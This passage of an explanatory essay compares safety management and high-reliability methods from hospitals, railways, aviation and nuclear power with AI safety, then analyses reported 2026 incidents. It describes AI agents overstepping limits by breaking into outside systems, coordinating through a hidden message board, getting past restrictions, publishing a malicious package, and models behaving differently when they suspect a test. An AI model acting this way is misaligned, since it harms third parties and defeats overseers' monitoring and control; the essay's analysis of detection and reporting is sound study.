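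Every hospital took part, so there was also no comparison group. Other efforts to improve care were under way at the same time, and each hospital introduced its SMS alongside the clinical priorities, so nobody can say how much of any improvement came from the SMS. Zhelev and colleagues conclude that the programme as a whole helped improve some aspects of safety. Results varied considerably between hospitals and departments, and depended partly on the enthusiasm and skill of the people leading the work.

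### High-reliability programmes in hospitals

Hospitals have also tried to copy HROs, usually by training staff to speak up, having managers discuss safety every day and investigating errors more thoroughly. The US Department of Veterans Affairs, which runs a large hospital system, published a review of the evidence in 2019 while introducing its own programme. Its reviewers found that hospitals that had run broad programmes for at least two years reported fewer serious safety events. But they rated the evidence as weak because each programme had been studied only once, and those studies had serious flaws.

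In one of the best-known results, Stephen Muething and colleagues reported in 2012 that serious safety events at Cincinnati Children's Hospital had fallen from 0.9 to 0.3 per 10,000 patient-days, adjusted for outpatient work. The average gap between events rose from 19 days to 55. That is a fall from about 19 events a year to seven, which is too large to put down to chance. But the researchers compared the hospital only with its own past, and identifying a serious safety event is partly a matter of judgement, because someone has to decide whether staff departed from good practice and whether this harmed the patient. People who have worked hard on a safety programme may become a little less willing to classify an event as serious.

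Timing can also exaggerate results. Suppose a hospital averages ten serious events a year, and its managers start a programme after an alarming year with 15. The following year will probably have about ten even if the programme has no effect, and the managers will report that they have cut serious events by a third.

Later work has not changed this assessment much. PSNet's 2024 revision notes that few studies report how high-reliability principles affect patients. One Canadian health system had fewer falls, pressure injuries and hospital infections a year after starting its programme, and an American hospital for poorer patients also reduced infections. At other hospitals, medication errors and falls were less common where managers encouraged nurses to recommend changes. These gains are worthwhile, but falls and infections are familiar problems with known remedies, whereas the Berkeley researchers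 wanted to know how organisations avoid accidents they may never have had.

A hospital that runs an HRO programme may not become an HRO. PSNet describes high reliability as a frame of mind rather than a structure. An evaluator can count the nurses who attended the training, but will find it harder to tell whether they now question easy explanations. If infections don't fall, the evaluator may not know whether the principles failed or the staff never adopted them.

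### Has anyone tested resilience engineering?

The evidence for resilience engineering is weaker still. Birkeli et al. (2025) wrote that practical tools for learning from work that goes well were only starting to emerge in health care, and that nobody had yet reviewed them systematically. According to Patient Safety Learning's *The implementation of Safety Management Systems in healthcare* (2025), all five countries in the review by Zhelev and colleagues had adopted newer ideas in their patient safety policies, including learning from successful practice, but there was no robust evidence that these ideas made patients safer.

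Some experiments outside the field come closer to a fair test. In 2018 Annemarie Landman and colleagues had two groups of pilots practise handling malfunctions in a flight simulator. One group knew what to expect, while the other faced varied problems without warning. The second group later coped better with a new surprise. This supports the claim that people can learn to handle events they haven't rehearsed. But the experiment was small and measured flying in a simulator, not accidents.

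Resilience engineers could run similar tests on whole teams. For example, a company could hold unannounced drills for 20 teams, train ten of them, chosen at random, and then measure how quickly all 20 recovered from a different failure. This would test the ability that resilience engineers say they are improving, though it would not prove that the training prevented disasters.

### When the safety system exists mainly on paper

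Reviewers usually count an organisation as having an SMS if it holds a certificate or says it has one. Accident investigators can look more closely, and *The Investigation of Safety Management Systems and Safety Culture*, a working paper for practitioners, advises them to ask how the SMS was meant to control the risk and why that control failed. At some companies, much of the SMS had never been used.

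#### Lac-Mégantic

On the night of 5 July 2013, a driver working alone for the Montreal, Maine and Atlantic Railway (MMA) parked a train with 72 tank cars of crude oil on a slope above the Quebec town of Lac-Mégantic. He set seven hand brakes and tested them, but he left the locomotives' air brakes on during the test, so he couldn't tell whether the hand brakes alone would hold the train. Later a fire broke out on the lead locomotive, and firefighters shut down its engine, which had been maintaining the pressure in the air brakes. The air slowly leaked away, and the train rolled into the town and derailed at about 65 miles per hour. The explosions and fire killed 47 people.

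The Transportation Safety Board of Canada calculated that the train had needed at least 17 hand brakes. Canada had required railways to have an SMS since 2001. MMA wrote one in 2002 but didn't start putting it into practice until 2010, and by 2013 it still wasn't working properly. Some essential processes were missing, and staff made little use of others. The Board also criticised the regulator, Transport Canada, for auditing the railway too rarely and not making sure it corrected recurring problems.

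If MMA never really had an SMS, as a supporter of SMSs could argue, its accident is no evidence against a working SMS. It can still be evidence against a law that requires every railway to have one. Suppose a working SMS cuts a company's accidents by 25%. If the companies that would put one into practice have 80% of all accidents, the law would reduce accidents by 20%. If careless companies that comply only on paper have half of all accidents, the law would reduce accidents by only 12.5%. Medical researchers deal with a similar problem by counting every patient prescribed a drug, including those who never took it.

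The defence can also become circular. Thomas quotes a 2006 review which found that accidents had fallen less than expected after companies adopted management systems. Most practitioners still believed in "effective" systems and blamed the results on companies that had failed to adopt effective ones. Similarly, NTSB's *Implement Safety Management Systems in Aviation* assures operators that an effective SMS will reduce the risk of accidents. If people judge an SMS effective only when no accident follows, that claim can't be proved wrong. They need to define an effective system before they know whether it has had an accident.

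#### Boeing

In both 737 MAX crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, flight-control software pushed the aircraft's nose down because of false readings from a single sensor. American law did not yet require aircraft manufacturers to have an SMS, so the crashes can't be evidence that a mandatory SMS failed.

Boeing then developed an SMS voluntarily. Congress had ordered an independent panel to examine the company's safety culture, and the FAA published the panel's report in February 2024. The panel reviewed more than 4,000 pages of company documents and drew on more than 250 interviews. An auditor who read only the documents would have missed most of the problems the panel found. It reported that Boeing's written procedures followed the international and American frameworks, but that many employees could not explain what the SMS was for or what part they played in it, and some doubted that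 they could report problems without retaliation.

On 5 January 2024, a few weeks before the report came out, a door plug (a panel that fills an unused exit) blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 as it climbed from Portland, Oregon. Nobody died. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US transport accidents, found that four bolts were missing. Workers at Boeing's factory had opened the plug so that contractors could repair rivets, then closed it without replacing the bolts. Nobody had made the required record of the removal, so nobody knew that the plug needed an inspection.

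In its final report in 2025, the NTSB judged Boeing's voluntary SMS inadequate and found that it had not identified and reduced risks in advance. Staff had also failed to follow the procedure for recording removed parts on earlier occasions. An SMS that counted only recorded removals could not have revealed the unrecorded ones. Managers would have needed a second source to check against the removal records, such as a list of repairs that required opening the plug.

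#### The Australian study now under way

The ATSB has returned to the subject with a study of SMSs at airlines and other air transport operators (AS-2025-005, listed under 17 October 2025). *Safety study into the limitations in the application of safety management systems* reports that several recent investigations had found significant problems in how operators introduced and used these systems. The ATSB aims to document common deficiencies and how the parts of an SMS depend on one another. In June 2026 it still described the study as in progress, with a final report to follow.

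The study's results may help operators find weaknesses like those at MMA and Boeing. They probably won't settle whether SMSs reduce accidents, because the study looks for faults in existing systems and doesn't compare operators with and without an SMS.

### What each kind of study can establish

| Kind of study | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Staff survey | Whether people understand the system and feel able to report problems | Whether fewer people are harmed |
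| Before-and-after figures from one organisation | Whether recorded harm fell after the programme began | Whether the programme caused the fall |
| Matched comparison over time | The likely average effect on common injuries | The effect on disasters, and which component mattered |
| Accident investigation | How one organisation's controls failed | How often similar controls have prevented an accident |
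| Randomised trial | Whether the programme caused a change in what researchers measured | The effect on accidents too rare to count |

Randomised trials may be more practical than Darby suggests, because no one has to go without the programme permanently. An airline with 12 bases could draw lots to decide which three start each year. Every base would have the programme by the fourth year, and until then researchers could compare the bases that had started with those still waiting.

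The researchers should use flight recorder data to count unstable approaches. These are far more common than accidents, and the count wouldn't depend on pilots' willingness to report them. At 10 per 1,000 flights, the 355 events in the earlier calculation would take about 35,500 flights in each group instead of 355 million. The airline would need somewhat more, because flights from the same base share pilots and runways. It would also need separate evidence that preventing unstable approaches prevents accidents.

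## How far do lessons from aviation and nuclear power apply to AI?

Suppose the bakery hands its delivery planning to an AI agent, a system that uses tools to take a series of actions towards a goal. The agent can read orders, plan routes and message the driver. It relies on a language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text to produce more text. The model, its tools and permissions, its users and the bakery together form a deployed AI system. The owner wants to know whether methods from airlines and power stations would help her find hazards in that system.

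### The case for borrowing

Every AI system works inside some organisation. Dietterich (2018) therefore argues in *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations* that in high-risk uses, people and AI must work together as a high-reliability organisation. He cites the US Navy as a precedent. In 1988 the cruiser *Vincennes*, which carried the Aegis automated defence system, shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people on board. The Navy then reportedly adopted high-reliability practices on its Aegis cruisers.

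Dietterich wants AI systems to watch for anomalies and near misses, and to send each problem to the person best able to solve it. He also thinks nobody should use AI where the surrounding organisation can't be highly reliable. At 15 public events, face-recognition software helped the South Wales police to catch 234 wanted people, but it raised 2,451 false alarms, so 91% of its alarms were wrong. Officers at a public event could check each alarm before acting, but an officer with the same software in a body camera could not do so while facing someone he believes is armed. Before deploying AI, managers can usefully ask who will deal with its errors and whether those people will have time.

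Dietterich's third proposal is less convincing. He would have AI systems monitor the people they work with for complacency and overconfidence, and halt operations when they detect either. That gives the power to stop work to the system whose reliability is in doubt, and stopping is not always safe. The paper is a short proposal, and there is only weak evidence from hospitals that high-reliability programmes prevent harm.

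Kroll and colleagues argue that safety belongs to the whole system, so nobody can establish it by testing the model alone. One of their examples is a model that helped choose which American patients would receive extra care. It used the cost of a patient's treatment as a stand-in for how ill they were. Black patients had less spent on them for the same conditions, so the model underestimated their needs. Such a model can predict costs accurately and still harm patients, much as the Mars Polar Lander crashed with every part working as designed.

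Kroll and colleagues also argue that AI is not too new for traditional safety methods, since large internet companies already keep complex, constantly changing software running reliably. Engineers and managers at these companies agree in advance on an "error budget". If a service must be available 99.9% of the time, it can be down for about 43 minutes in 30 days. Once those minutes are used up, the engineers can delay new features. Managers accept the rule before they know which launch it will delay, so they find it harder to argue for an exception. Kroll and colleagues concede that this works partly because outages hurt the company itself. If an AI system harms strangers but not its owner, they expect that regulation or other outside pressure will have to give the owner a reason to prevent the harm.

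### Do AI laboratories resemble NASA before *Challenger*?

Barkett and colleagues argue that the companies developing the most capable AI models show four mechanisms that preceded past disasters.

| Mechanism | Earlier case | What they see in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Production pressure | With the launch schedule slipping, engineers had to prove that *Challenger* was unsafe. | Companies, and the United States and China, race one another. |
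| False assurance from past success | Each flight that survived O-ring damage made the next easier to approve. | Companies treat passed tests and uneventful releases as proof of safety. |
| Structural secrecy | Staff at Three Mile Island handled anomalies informally, so warnings did not reach people who could act. | Safety researchers' concerns may not reach those who decide on a release. |
| Erosion of independent oversight | Boeing employees did much of the FAA's safety analysis of the 737 MAX. | Companies define, run and enforce their own safety tests. |

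Testimony from David Robinson, who helped draft OpenAI's rules for managing dangerous capabilities, supports them. He left the company in 2026 after AI agents broke out of their test environments in several incidents. He wrote that OpenAI was moving too fast from one launch to the next to take enough care, according to People Matters' *Former OpenAI safety employee warns company culture is failing to keep pace*. He wants AI companies to run like nuclear power stations or busy airports. OpenAI replied that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down. Robinson is only one witness, though a well-placed one. OpenAI's pauses do not refute him, because NASA also postponed some launches and still took too little care over others.

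The historical argument has the reverse of the weakness in early research on high-reliability organisations, because all three of its cases ended in disaster. Barkett and colleagues had a good reason to choose them, since investigators had documented them exhaustively and organisations that have not had an accident rarely give outsiders such access to their records. But without safe organisations for comparison, the cases cannot show how well production pressure predicts disaster. Suppose every organisation heading for disaster is under production pressure, and so are 90% of those that are not. Finding such pressure at an AI company would then raise the estimated odds of disaster by a factor of only about 1.1. If 30% of the safe organisations were under pressure instead, the factor would be about 3.3.

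Nobody has measured that percentage. Barkett and colleagues cite as support a review of 33 studies that found signs of the normalisation of deviance in every industry it examined. But if the mechanisms are also common in organisations that never have a disaster, finding them is a poor way to tell which organisations will have one.

Barkett and colleagues accept that resignations and rewritten safety policies fit a company that is learning as well as one that is drifting. To tell them apart, they expect a learning company to change its policies after new safety findings and a drifting one to change them after its competitors' moves. Researchers could check this against published policies, though it will be difficult when a safety finding and a competitor's launch come in the same month. Barkett and colleagues also acknowledge that AI companies know far more about these dangers than NASA or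 Boeing did, but doubt that awareness is enough. Their argument is a good reason to look for drift at these companies, but it does not show that any of them has drifted.

### New versions and identical copies

Boeing had five decades of experience with earlier 737s when it certified the 737 MAX, whereas the supplier of the bakery's agent may replace the model after a few weeks. If the agent produces 10,000 delivery plans a day across all the supplier's customers and the model changes every 30 days, each version produces 300,000 plans. If none of those plans causes an accident, the rule of three puts that version's accident rate at no more than about 1 in 100,000 plans. A year without accidents would lower that limit to about 1 in 1.2 million, but only if every version were equally safe. Barkett and colleagues recommend treating earlier success as precedent rather than proof, and collecting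 separate safety evidence for each new generation.

The record can lose its value even if the model stays the same. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) notes that a model's behaviour depends strongly on its instructions, its tools and how people work with it. If the owner lets the agent phone customers as well as message the driver, she has a new system to assess.

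Frequent changes make alert levels less useful, because analysts calculate them from a stable history. A target fixed in advance still works. The American aviation rule that requires a new risk assessment for every revised system becomes more important, but also harder to follow, when revisions come every month. The supplier has one advantage over an airline, which is that it can give the new version to a small, randomly chosen group of customers and compare their results with everyone else's.

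Copies of a model also tend to make the same mistakes. Pilots who misread a chart will do so in different ways, but a thousand copies of one model may all misread it in the same way. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) cites earlier theoretical work in which institutions that use the same model make perfectly correlated errors. Aviation has had a similar problem, as every 737 MAX had the same flawed flight-control software. Kroll and colleagues give a newer example, in which a badly formatted update to a security program stopped computers around the world and disrupted transport and financial markets.

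This makes backups less useful. A second copy of a model resembles the Shuttle's second O-ring, which could fail for the same reason as the first, more than it resembles a second sailor checking the arresting gear. Dietterich recommended combining different models, but that helps less than he may have hoped. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes a study in which 12 models wrote programs for 224 problems. Programs from different models failed the same tests far more often than they would have if their errors were independent. A majority vote among five of them improved reliability by less than half as much as it would have with independent errors. The paper also cites evidence that models' errors become more alike as the models become more capable.

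It is uncertain how much of this similarity comes from the models themselves. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) argues that the answer depends on what a researcher means by independence. Suppose two models each answer 80% of questions correctly. If their errors were spread at random, both would be wrong on 4% of questions. But if 60% of the questions are so easy that both models always get them right, and each independently gets half of the rest right, both will be wrong on 10%. This can happen even if the models share no flaw. Someone who uses one model to check the other should still expect both to be wrong on 10% of questions.

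Reporting systems, on the other hand, become more valuable with AI. If one bakery's agent sends a van past a school at 8.30, the same could happen to any customer with the same model and a similar set-up. One report could warn all of them, and the supplier could correct every copy at once, whereas in 1974 United's warning would have had to reach TWA's pilots one by one.

### Uses nobody planned and causes nobody can see

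A safety management system starts from a description of the operation. *Safe AI* (2022) argues that AI systems break three assumptions of traditional safety engineering: that a responsible person can take over, that the machine behaves predictably, and that the operating conditions are well defined. The developer of a general-purpose model can't list everything that customers will do with it. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025) calls "safe general-purpose AI" an oxymoron and suggests using simpler, more specialised systems for many safety-critical jobs.

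The bakery knows its roads, its driver and the school's timetable, so it is better placed than the developer to write a reasonable list of hazards for its own use of the model. That list will go out of date if staff start asking the agent for advice on allergies, so comparing work as imagined with work as done, as resilience engineers do, is especially useful here. A change of place can matter as much as a change of task. At a workshop reported in the National Academies' *Human and Organizational Factors in AI Risk Management* (2025), the engineer Missy Cummings said that Cruise had taken its self-driving cars to San Francisco without training them enough on articulated buses.

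The assumption that a person can take over gets weaker as the AI improves. David Bates, a patient-safety researcher, told the same workshop that he expected people to watch AI less closely as it became more accurate. Someone who checks 100 plans a day will see about ten errors a day if the agent gets one plan in ten wrong. If it gets one in 10,000 wrong, the checker will wait 100 days on average to see an error, and may have stopped looking carefully well before then. Another speaker, Melissa Valentine, described a study in which automation left fewer people with enough experience to know when to step in. A high-reliability organisation would have to keep training people in work they no longer normally do.

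Lessons from aviation and nuclear power are also harder to apply because the causes of AI failures are poorly understood. Engineers could take an O-ring out of a booster and measure the damage, but developers often can't explain why a language model produced a particular output. Barkett and colleagues add that it is often unclear whether odd behaviour is a warning or normal for the system. Both problems make accidents harder to investigate, and they particularly affect precursor analysis, which needs a model of how one failure leads to the next. Language models may also give different answers to the same question. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) notes that aviation standards require flight-critical software to produce consistent outputs.

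This difference is easy to exaggerate. Nobody can inspect a pilot's thoughts either, and flying became very safe with pilots in control. But researchers have studied human error for decades and know a good deal about when people get tired or distracted, whereas a new model may fail in unfamiliar ways. Unlike crash investigators, people investigating an AI incident can run the same situation thousands of times, changing one detail at a time.

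Leveson's method of hazard analysis may transfer better because it does not require probabilities or an explanation of the model's inner workings. Analysts draw a diagram of who or what can give commands, and what information comes back. In the bakery, the agent sends routes to the driver but receives no information about school hours. The owner could add a simple program that rejects any route past the school between 8.20 and 8.45. The program would work regardless of which model planned the route or why. Kroll and colleagues favour this method, but say its usefulness for AI is still an open question. They also warn that people may assume a system is safe because its analysis is complete.

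### People who want the system to fail

Most of the methods described so far assume that the people involved want to avoid an accident. Suppose the agent will reveal customers' addresses in response to one oddly worded request in a million. An honest customer will almost never use that wording, but a thief who has learned it can use it every time. The error rate in ordinary use is therefore a poor measure of the danger from deliberate misuse.

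The risk of misuse also complicates reporting. Anyone can search the published reports in the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which makes pilots safer. But if a detailed report of a flaw in an AI system is published before the flaw is fixed, criminals could use the report to exploit it. AI companies may have to share some reports privately first, which would make it harder for outsiders to see whether anyone had acted on them.

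Preoccupation with failure suits this problem, because staff who assume the system can fail in ways nobody has seen will try to break it themselves. But measures against attackers can create new hazards. After the attacks of September 2001, airlines fitted cockpit doors that hijackers could not force open. In 2015 a Germanwings co-pilot used such a door to lock out the captain, then flew the aircraft into a mountain, killing all 150 people on board. An AI company should put its defences against misuse through the same hazard analysis as any other change.

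### More records than anyone can read

AI companies can keep a complete record of what a system received, answered and did in every use, which aviation has never had. Flight recorders log selected measurements, and observers on a few hundred flights will probably miss a problem that occurs once in 10,000 flights. In a complete log of a million conversations, a problem that rare would appear about 100 times. Kroll and colleagues point out that software is easier to trace in full than many engineered products, though developers often keep only haphazard notes of why they made their decisions.

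Someone still has to find those 100 conversations. Suppose a detection program catches 90 of them and wrongly flags one in 1,000 of the others. It would raise about 1,090 alarms, of which only 8% would be genuine. Checking them at ten minutes each would occupy 23 reviewers for an eight-hour day. The South Wales police had a similar proportion of false alarms, but had to check an average of only about 180 alarms per event.

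The logs also record only what happens in the software. The supplier can see that the agent sent the driver a route, but not that the van then braked hard in front of a child. Only the driver or a bystander can report that, so complete logs reduce the need for observers much more than the need for voluntary reports.

### When the system may recognise a test

An O-ring works the same whether or not an engineer is watching, but pilots may fly more carefully with an observer in the cockpit. Machines can also behave differently under observation if someone designs them to. Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to recognise an emissions test and reduce their pollution only while it lasted, and independent researchers exposed the discrepancy by measuring the exhaust on the road. Language models can also tell tests from real use, even if nobody intended them to, an ability researchers call evaluation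 awareness.

*EvalDetectBench* (2026) found that leading models could tell records of tests from records of real use at rates well above chance. Given one of each, four openly available models would rank the test as more test-like about 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A model that can do this when asked may not do it unprompted during a task. But *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reports a 2025 finding by OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models, that a model's reasoning about whether it was being tested could change how often it acted covertly.

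The size of the effect is disputed. *SayDo* (2026) tested models on hazardous tasks, including the control of simulated robots. One model acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes in which its written reasoning mentioned a possible test, and in 39% of the others. If it suspected a test in half of the episodes, its overall unsafe rate would be about 32%, nearly a fifth below the 39% expected in real use. This estimate assumes that suspecting a test made the model more cautious, but it may instead have suspected tests mainly when the danger was obvious and refusing was easiest. *SayDo* found no systematic influence on outcomes, and in one episode a model suspected a test, considered refusing and then followed the dangerous instruction. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* also cites experiments in which adding or removing reasoning about a possible test had at most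 a small effect.

A clean test record is weaker evidence of safety if the model may have recognised the tests. Suppose a company runs 3,000 tests without an unsafe action. The rule of three gives an upper limit of one in 1,000 for the rate of unsafe actions. But if the model recognised 90% of the tests and always behaves well when it does, only the other 300 are evidence of how it behaves in real use, and the limit rises to one in 100. If it recognised every test, the results set no limit, and another 30,000 tests of the same kind would not help, because a model that is safe only during tests would pass them too.

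Nobody knows what share of tests a model recognises. Counting how often it mentions being tested is not enough, because knowledge about tests may affect its behaviour without appearing in its written reasoning. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that one outside evaluator declined to issue an assessment of a leading model because the model mentioned being tested so often that the results were unreliable.

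Records from real use avoid part of this problem, as on-road emissions measurements did with Volkswagen's cars. They have gaps too, because the most dangerous situations may rarely arise in ordinary use. Before *Challenger*'s final launch, for example, no Shuttle had flown with booster joints that cold. Kroll and colleagues are right that much about AI is not exceptional, but evaluation awareness is the best argument against applying older methods unchanged, because aviation safety staff never had to consider whether an engine could detect that it was being tested.

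### Do the comparisons mislead?

Some critics think the comparison with nuclear technology does more harm than good. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) argued that the differences matter more than the similarities, partly because dozens of companies in many countries develop AI. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons from the nuclear field and collected further objections: AI is software with countless uses, it changes quickly, private companies dominate it, and experts disagree about its dangers.

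Many of these objections concern nuclear weapons and treaties. Foreign inspectors would have difficulty counting copies of a program, but a company that wants to monitor its own programs doesn't face that obstacle. Hatz also argues that a comparison can be useful even when it fails, because people learn from finding out why a nuclear policy would not work for AI. This is true of researchers who study the differences, but less so of a manager who copies a procedure and feels reassured. Hatz found the works on domestic safety regulation quite optimistic, but she included only works that used the nuclear field to make recommendations for AI, so her sample was unlikely to include people who thought the comparison worthless.

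Other sceptics worry that the engineering view leaves out important risks. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) argues that treating AI safety as a branch of safety engineering would exclude some work that belongs in the field. Kroll and colleagues, for example, set aside dangers from hypothetical future systems. A company that monitors only the harms its present system can cause may be unprepared for its next system. *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (2025), written by specialists in critical software, warns that people checking AI systems may address the wrong risks as well as use inadequate techniques.

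Nuclear engineers also start with agreements that AI companies lack. The NRC can rank very different events on one scale because it has defined the accident it most wants to avoid, damage to the reactor core, and has decided how likely that damage must be for an event to count as a precursor. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) points out that governments have not yet agreed on how much risk from AI is acceptable. Before an AI company could copy the NRC's programme, it would have to name its own equivalents of core damage and decide, preferably with the people at risk, what chance of each is too high.

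## What did the AI incidents of 2026 show about detection and reporting?

An AI company that copied the NRC's precursor programme would have had many events to analyse in 2026. During tests, agents built on models from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into the computers of outside organisations. Other problems appeared in systems people were already using.

| Incident | When it happened | When the developer knew | Whom the developer told |
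|---|---|---|---|
| An early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems during a test | January | August | The affected parties, then the public in September |
| Three other Claude models did the same | From April | 24 July | The affected organisations on 27 July, the public on 30 July |
| An OpenAI model got past its restrictions while staff were using it | Undated, some weeks before 20 July | During use | The public on 20 July |
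| An OpenAI agent accessed a Medicare portal | 18 June | August | The US government on 10 September |
| OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, during a test | 11–13 July | 20 July | Hugging Face on 20 July, the public on 21 July |

The government learned of the access to Medicare, the American public health insurance programme, 84 days after it happened. OpenAI found out in August, 44 to 74 days after the access depending on the exact day, and took another 10 to 40 days to report it. A reporting deadline could have shortened only the time between discovery and report.

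### Systems in use

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built to work alone for very long periods. In one case, staff told it to post its results only on an internal chat service, but the project's instructions were to post them on a public website. The model spent an hour getting past its restrictions to post them there, whereas earlier models had given up.

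OpenAI had given only limited access and was monitoring the model, so it could pause access when such problems appeared. It turned the failures into new tests and built a monitor that reviews a whole series of actions, because each action may look acceptable on its own, and then restored limited access. This approach is close to Wildavsky's advice to sample the unknown in small doses. But OpenAI gives no dates for the incidents or the pause, so outsiders can't tell how long the behaviour went on.

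When OpenAI replayed some of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. One of the missed actions was a command that would have stopped every process the model had permission to stop on a machine, but it timed out. The damage might have been small even if the command had run, but the timeout was luck and doesn't justify a low severity rating.

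The model was back in use several weeks before 20 July, so by the time OpenAI began the tests that led to the Hugging Face intrusion, it had probably learned that persistent models look for ways around restrictions. But it still monitored models' written reasoning mainly in internal coding, not in research tests. Turner found that before other disasters, too, one part of an organisation held information that another part needed.

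Anthropic disclosed a different failure on 14 August. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that filters meant to stop a model from helping to build biological weapons did not cover these chats from May 2025 to April 2026. An airline has to check that its risk controls still work. A similar check, sending a harmless test message that the filters should have blocked, could have revealed this gap on the first day.

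### What OpenAI noticed before the Hugging Face intrusion

The intrusion began in a test called ExploitGym, which measures how well a model can find and exploit software flaws. OpenAI ran it in a closed environment with some safeguards switched off. The agents were supposed to work separately, but they left messages for one another in an internal store of software packages. In its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, counted roughly 1,200 agents on this message board, about 700 of which joined the attack.

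According to the technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August, its staff had noticed related activity at least three times before the intrusion.

| Date | What staff noticed | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An internal team saw activity on an earlier message board and internet access that the rules did not allow. | In early July, the leaders of incident response still did not know about the board. |
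| 27 June | A security tool flagged a scan of the internal network. Responders traced it to ExploitGym and the message board. | On-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop. |
| 5 July | After the package store crashed, responders found that an intruder had taken administrator control of it. | They rebuilt the store, fixed the flaws they knew about and told its supplier. Cyber tests resumed on 7 July. |
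| 19 July | A security tool flagged unusual account activity in the package store. | Responders began stopping the tests and found the link to Hugging Face the next day. |

The people who responded to the incident on 27 June knew about the message board, but a week later the leaders of incident response did not know it existed. Similarly, NASA's warning about cold O-rings was in an 18-page analysis but was left out of the one-page chart that followed.

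In July staff treated the takeover mainly as a fault in the package store. They repaired the store, but agents reached the internet again early on 8 July by another route. OpenAI had trained the research model behind most of the attack while the first message board and the unintended internet access were available. The company says training had rewarded similar behaviour, which repairs to the store could not undo.

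Hugging Face discovered the intrusion first. Its staff cut off the agents' access on 13 July, two days after the agents entered its main systems. It published a warning on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. It also reported the attack to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face, but as a customer asking whether its own data were affected.

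The alert of 19 July concerned the agents' attacks on OpenAI's own systems, which OpenAI says played no part in the intrusion at Hugging Face. While investigating the alert, responders found Hugging Face passwords among files the agents had stored elsewhere. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those passwords after the intrusion, and both companies had found the same outside account in their records. Neither company could have made the connection so quickly from its own logs.

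AI providers' safeguards also slowed Hugging Face's investigation. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* reports that they could not distinguish someone investigating an attack from someone carrying one out, so the company had to run an openly available model on its own computers instead. OpenAI has since admitted Hugging Face to its programme for trusted cyber defenders.

### How much of this is hindsight?

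Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI had missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. OpenAI accepts that some early signals could have led to an earlier response, but adds that it has the benefit of hindsight. That caution is fair, because during a hacking test a network scan looks a lot like the behaviour the test is supposed to produce.

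An investigator judging the decision of 27 June would need to know how many similar alerts led to no serious harm. If responders received 50 such alerts a month, and one every two years led to serious harm, stopping the test every time would mean 1,199 unnecessary stops for each useful one. If they received only two a month, and one every two years still led to serious harm, there would be 47 unnecessary stops, and stopping would be much easier to justify.

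The decision to resume tests on 7 July is easier to criticise. Responders had found an intruder with administrator control, and they evidently suspected the agents, because they revoked the agents' credentials. A precursor analyst would have treated that defence as failed and asked what other defences still kept the agents off the internet. Containment depended largely on the package store having no other serious flaw, and OpenAI had little reason to assume that so soon after finding the first ones.

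OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. But OpenAI developed that monitoring knowing what to look for, so this is weaker evidence than detecting a new kind of incident would be. An earlier alert also might not have been enough, since staff received an alert on 27 June and let the test continue.

The tasks discussed on the message board were a warning sign that did not depend on interpreting the agents' behaviour. ExploitGym's creators had said that some of its tasks might be impossible, and OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898. Those 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks discussed, so each unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as each solved one. OpenAI calculated these percentages after the intrusion, but anyone could have listed the unsolved tasks beforehand.

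The same indicator appeared in at least two of Anthropic's four incidents, where a model had trouble reaching its intended target before it attacked a real organisation. A task that the model cannot complete as intended may therefore be a useful warning sign. To estimate how useful it is, the companies would also have to count the impossible tasks after which nothing went wrong.

### What Anthropic found when it searched its records

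Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review that began on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's announcement. Staff searched 141,006 test runs and found three incidents by the next day. The tests came from a contractor, Irregular. In each test, the model was told that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had given it access.

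The affected organisations had not reported the incidents, and the two that Anthropic could reach had not noticed anything. In one incident, a model published a malicious software package, which ran on 15 outside systems. The package site's security system removed it after about an hour, which limited the damage, but apparently nobody traced the package to Anthropic. A developer that waits for complaints from victims could therefore miss serious incidents.

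The first search also missed the January incident. In August, while collecting records for METR, Anthropic found that the search had left out a set of runs with internet access, which included that incident. Anthropic then scanned 481 million records. An initial filter selected 9.2 million of them, which a Claude model reviewed. The scan found the four known incidents again and no others of similar severity.

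Finding all four incidents is reassuring, but four is a small sample. If the scan had a chance *q* of catching any one incident, independently of the others, it would catch all four with probability *q*⁴. This probability is 5% when *q* is about 0.47, so the result is compatible with a scan that misses half of all incidents. The test also favoured the scan, because Anthropic already knew what these four incidents looked like.

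Anthropic also changed its explanation of the incidents. In July it described them as closer to operational failures than to failures of the models' training, because the models had written that they were in a simulation. It later said it should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs based on what they wrote. When researchers re-ran part of the incident in which Claude Mythos 5 had published the package, and made it clearer that the internet was real, the model still took harmful actions and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

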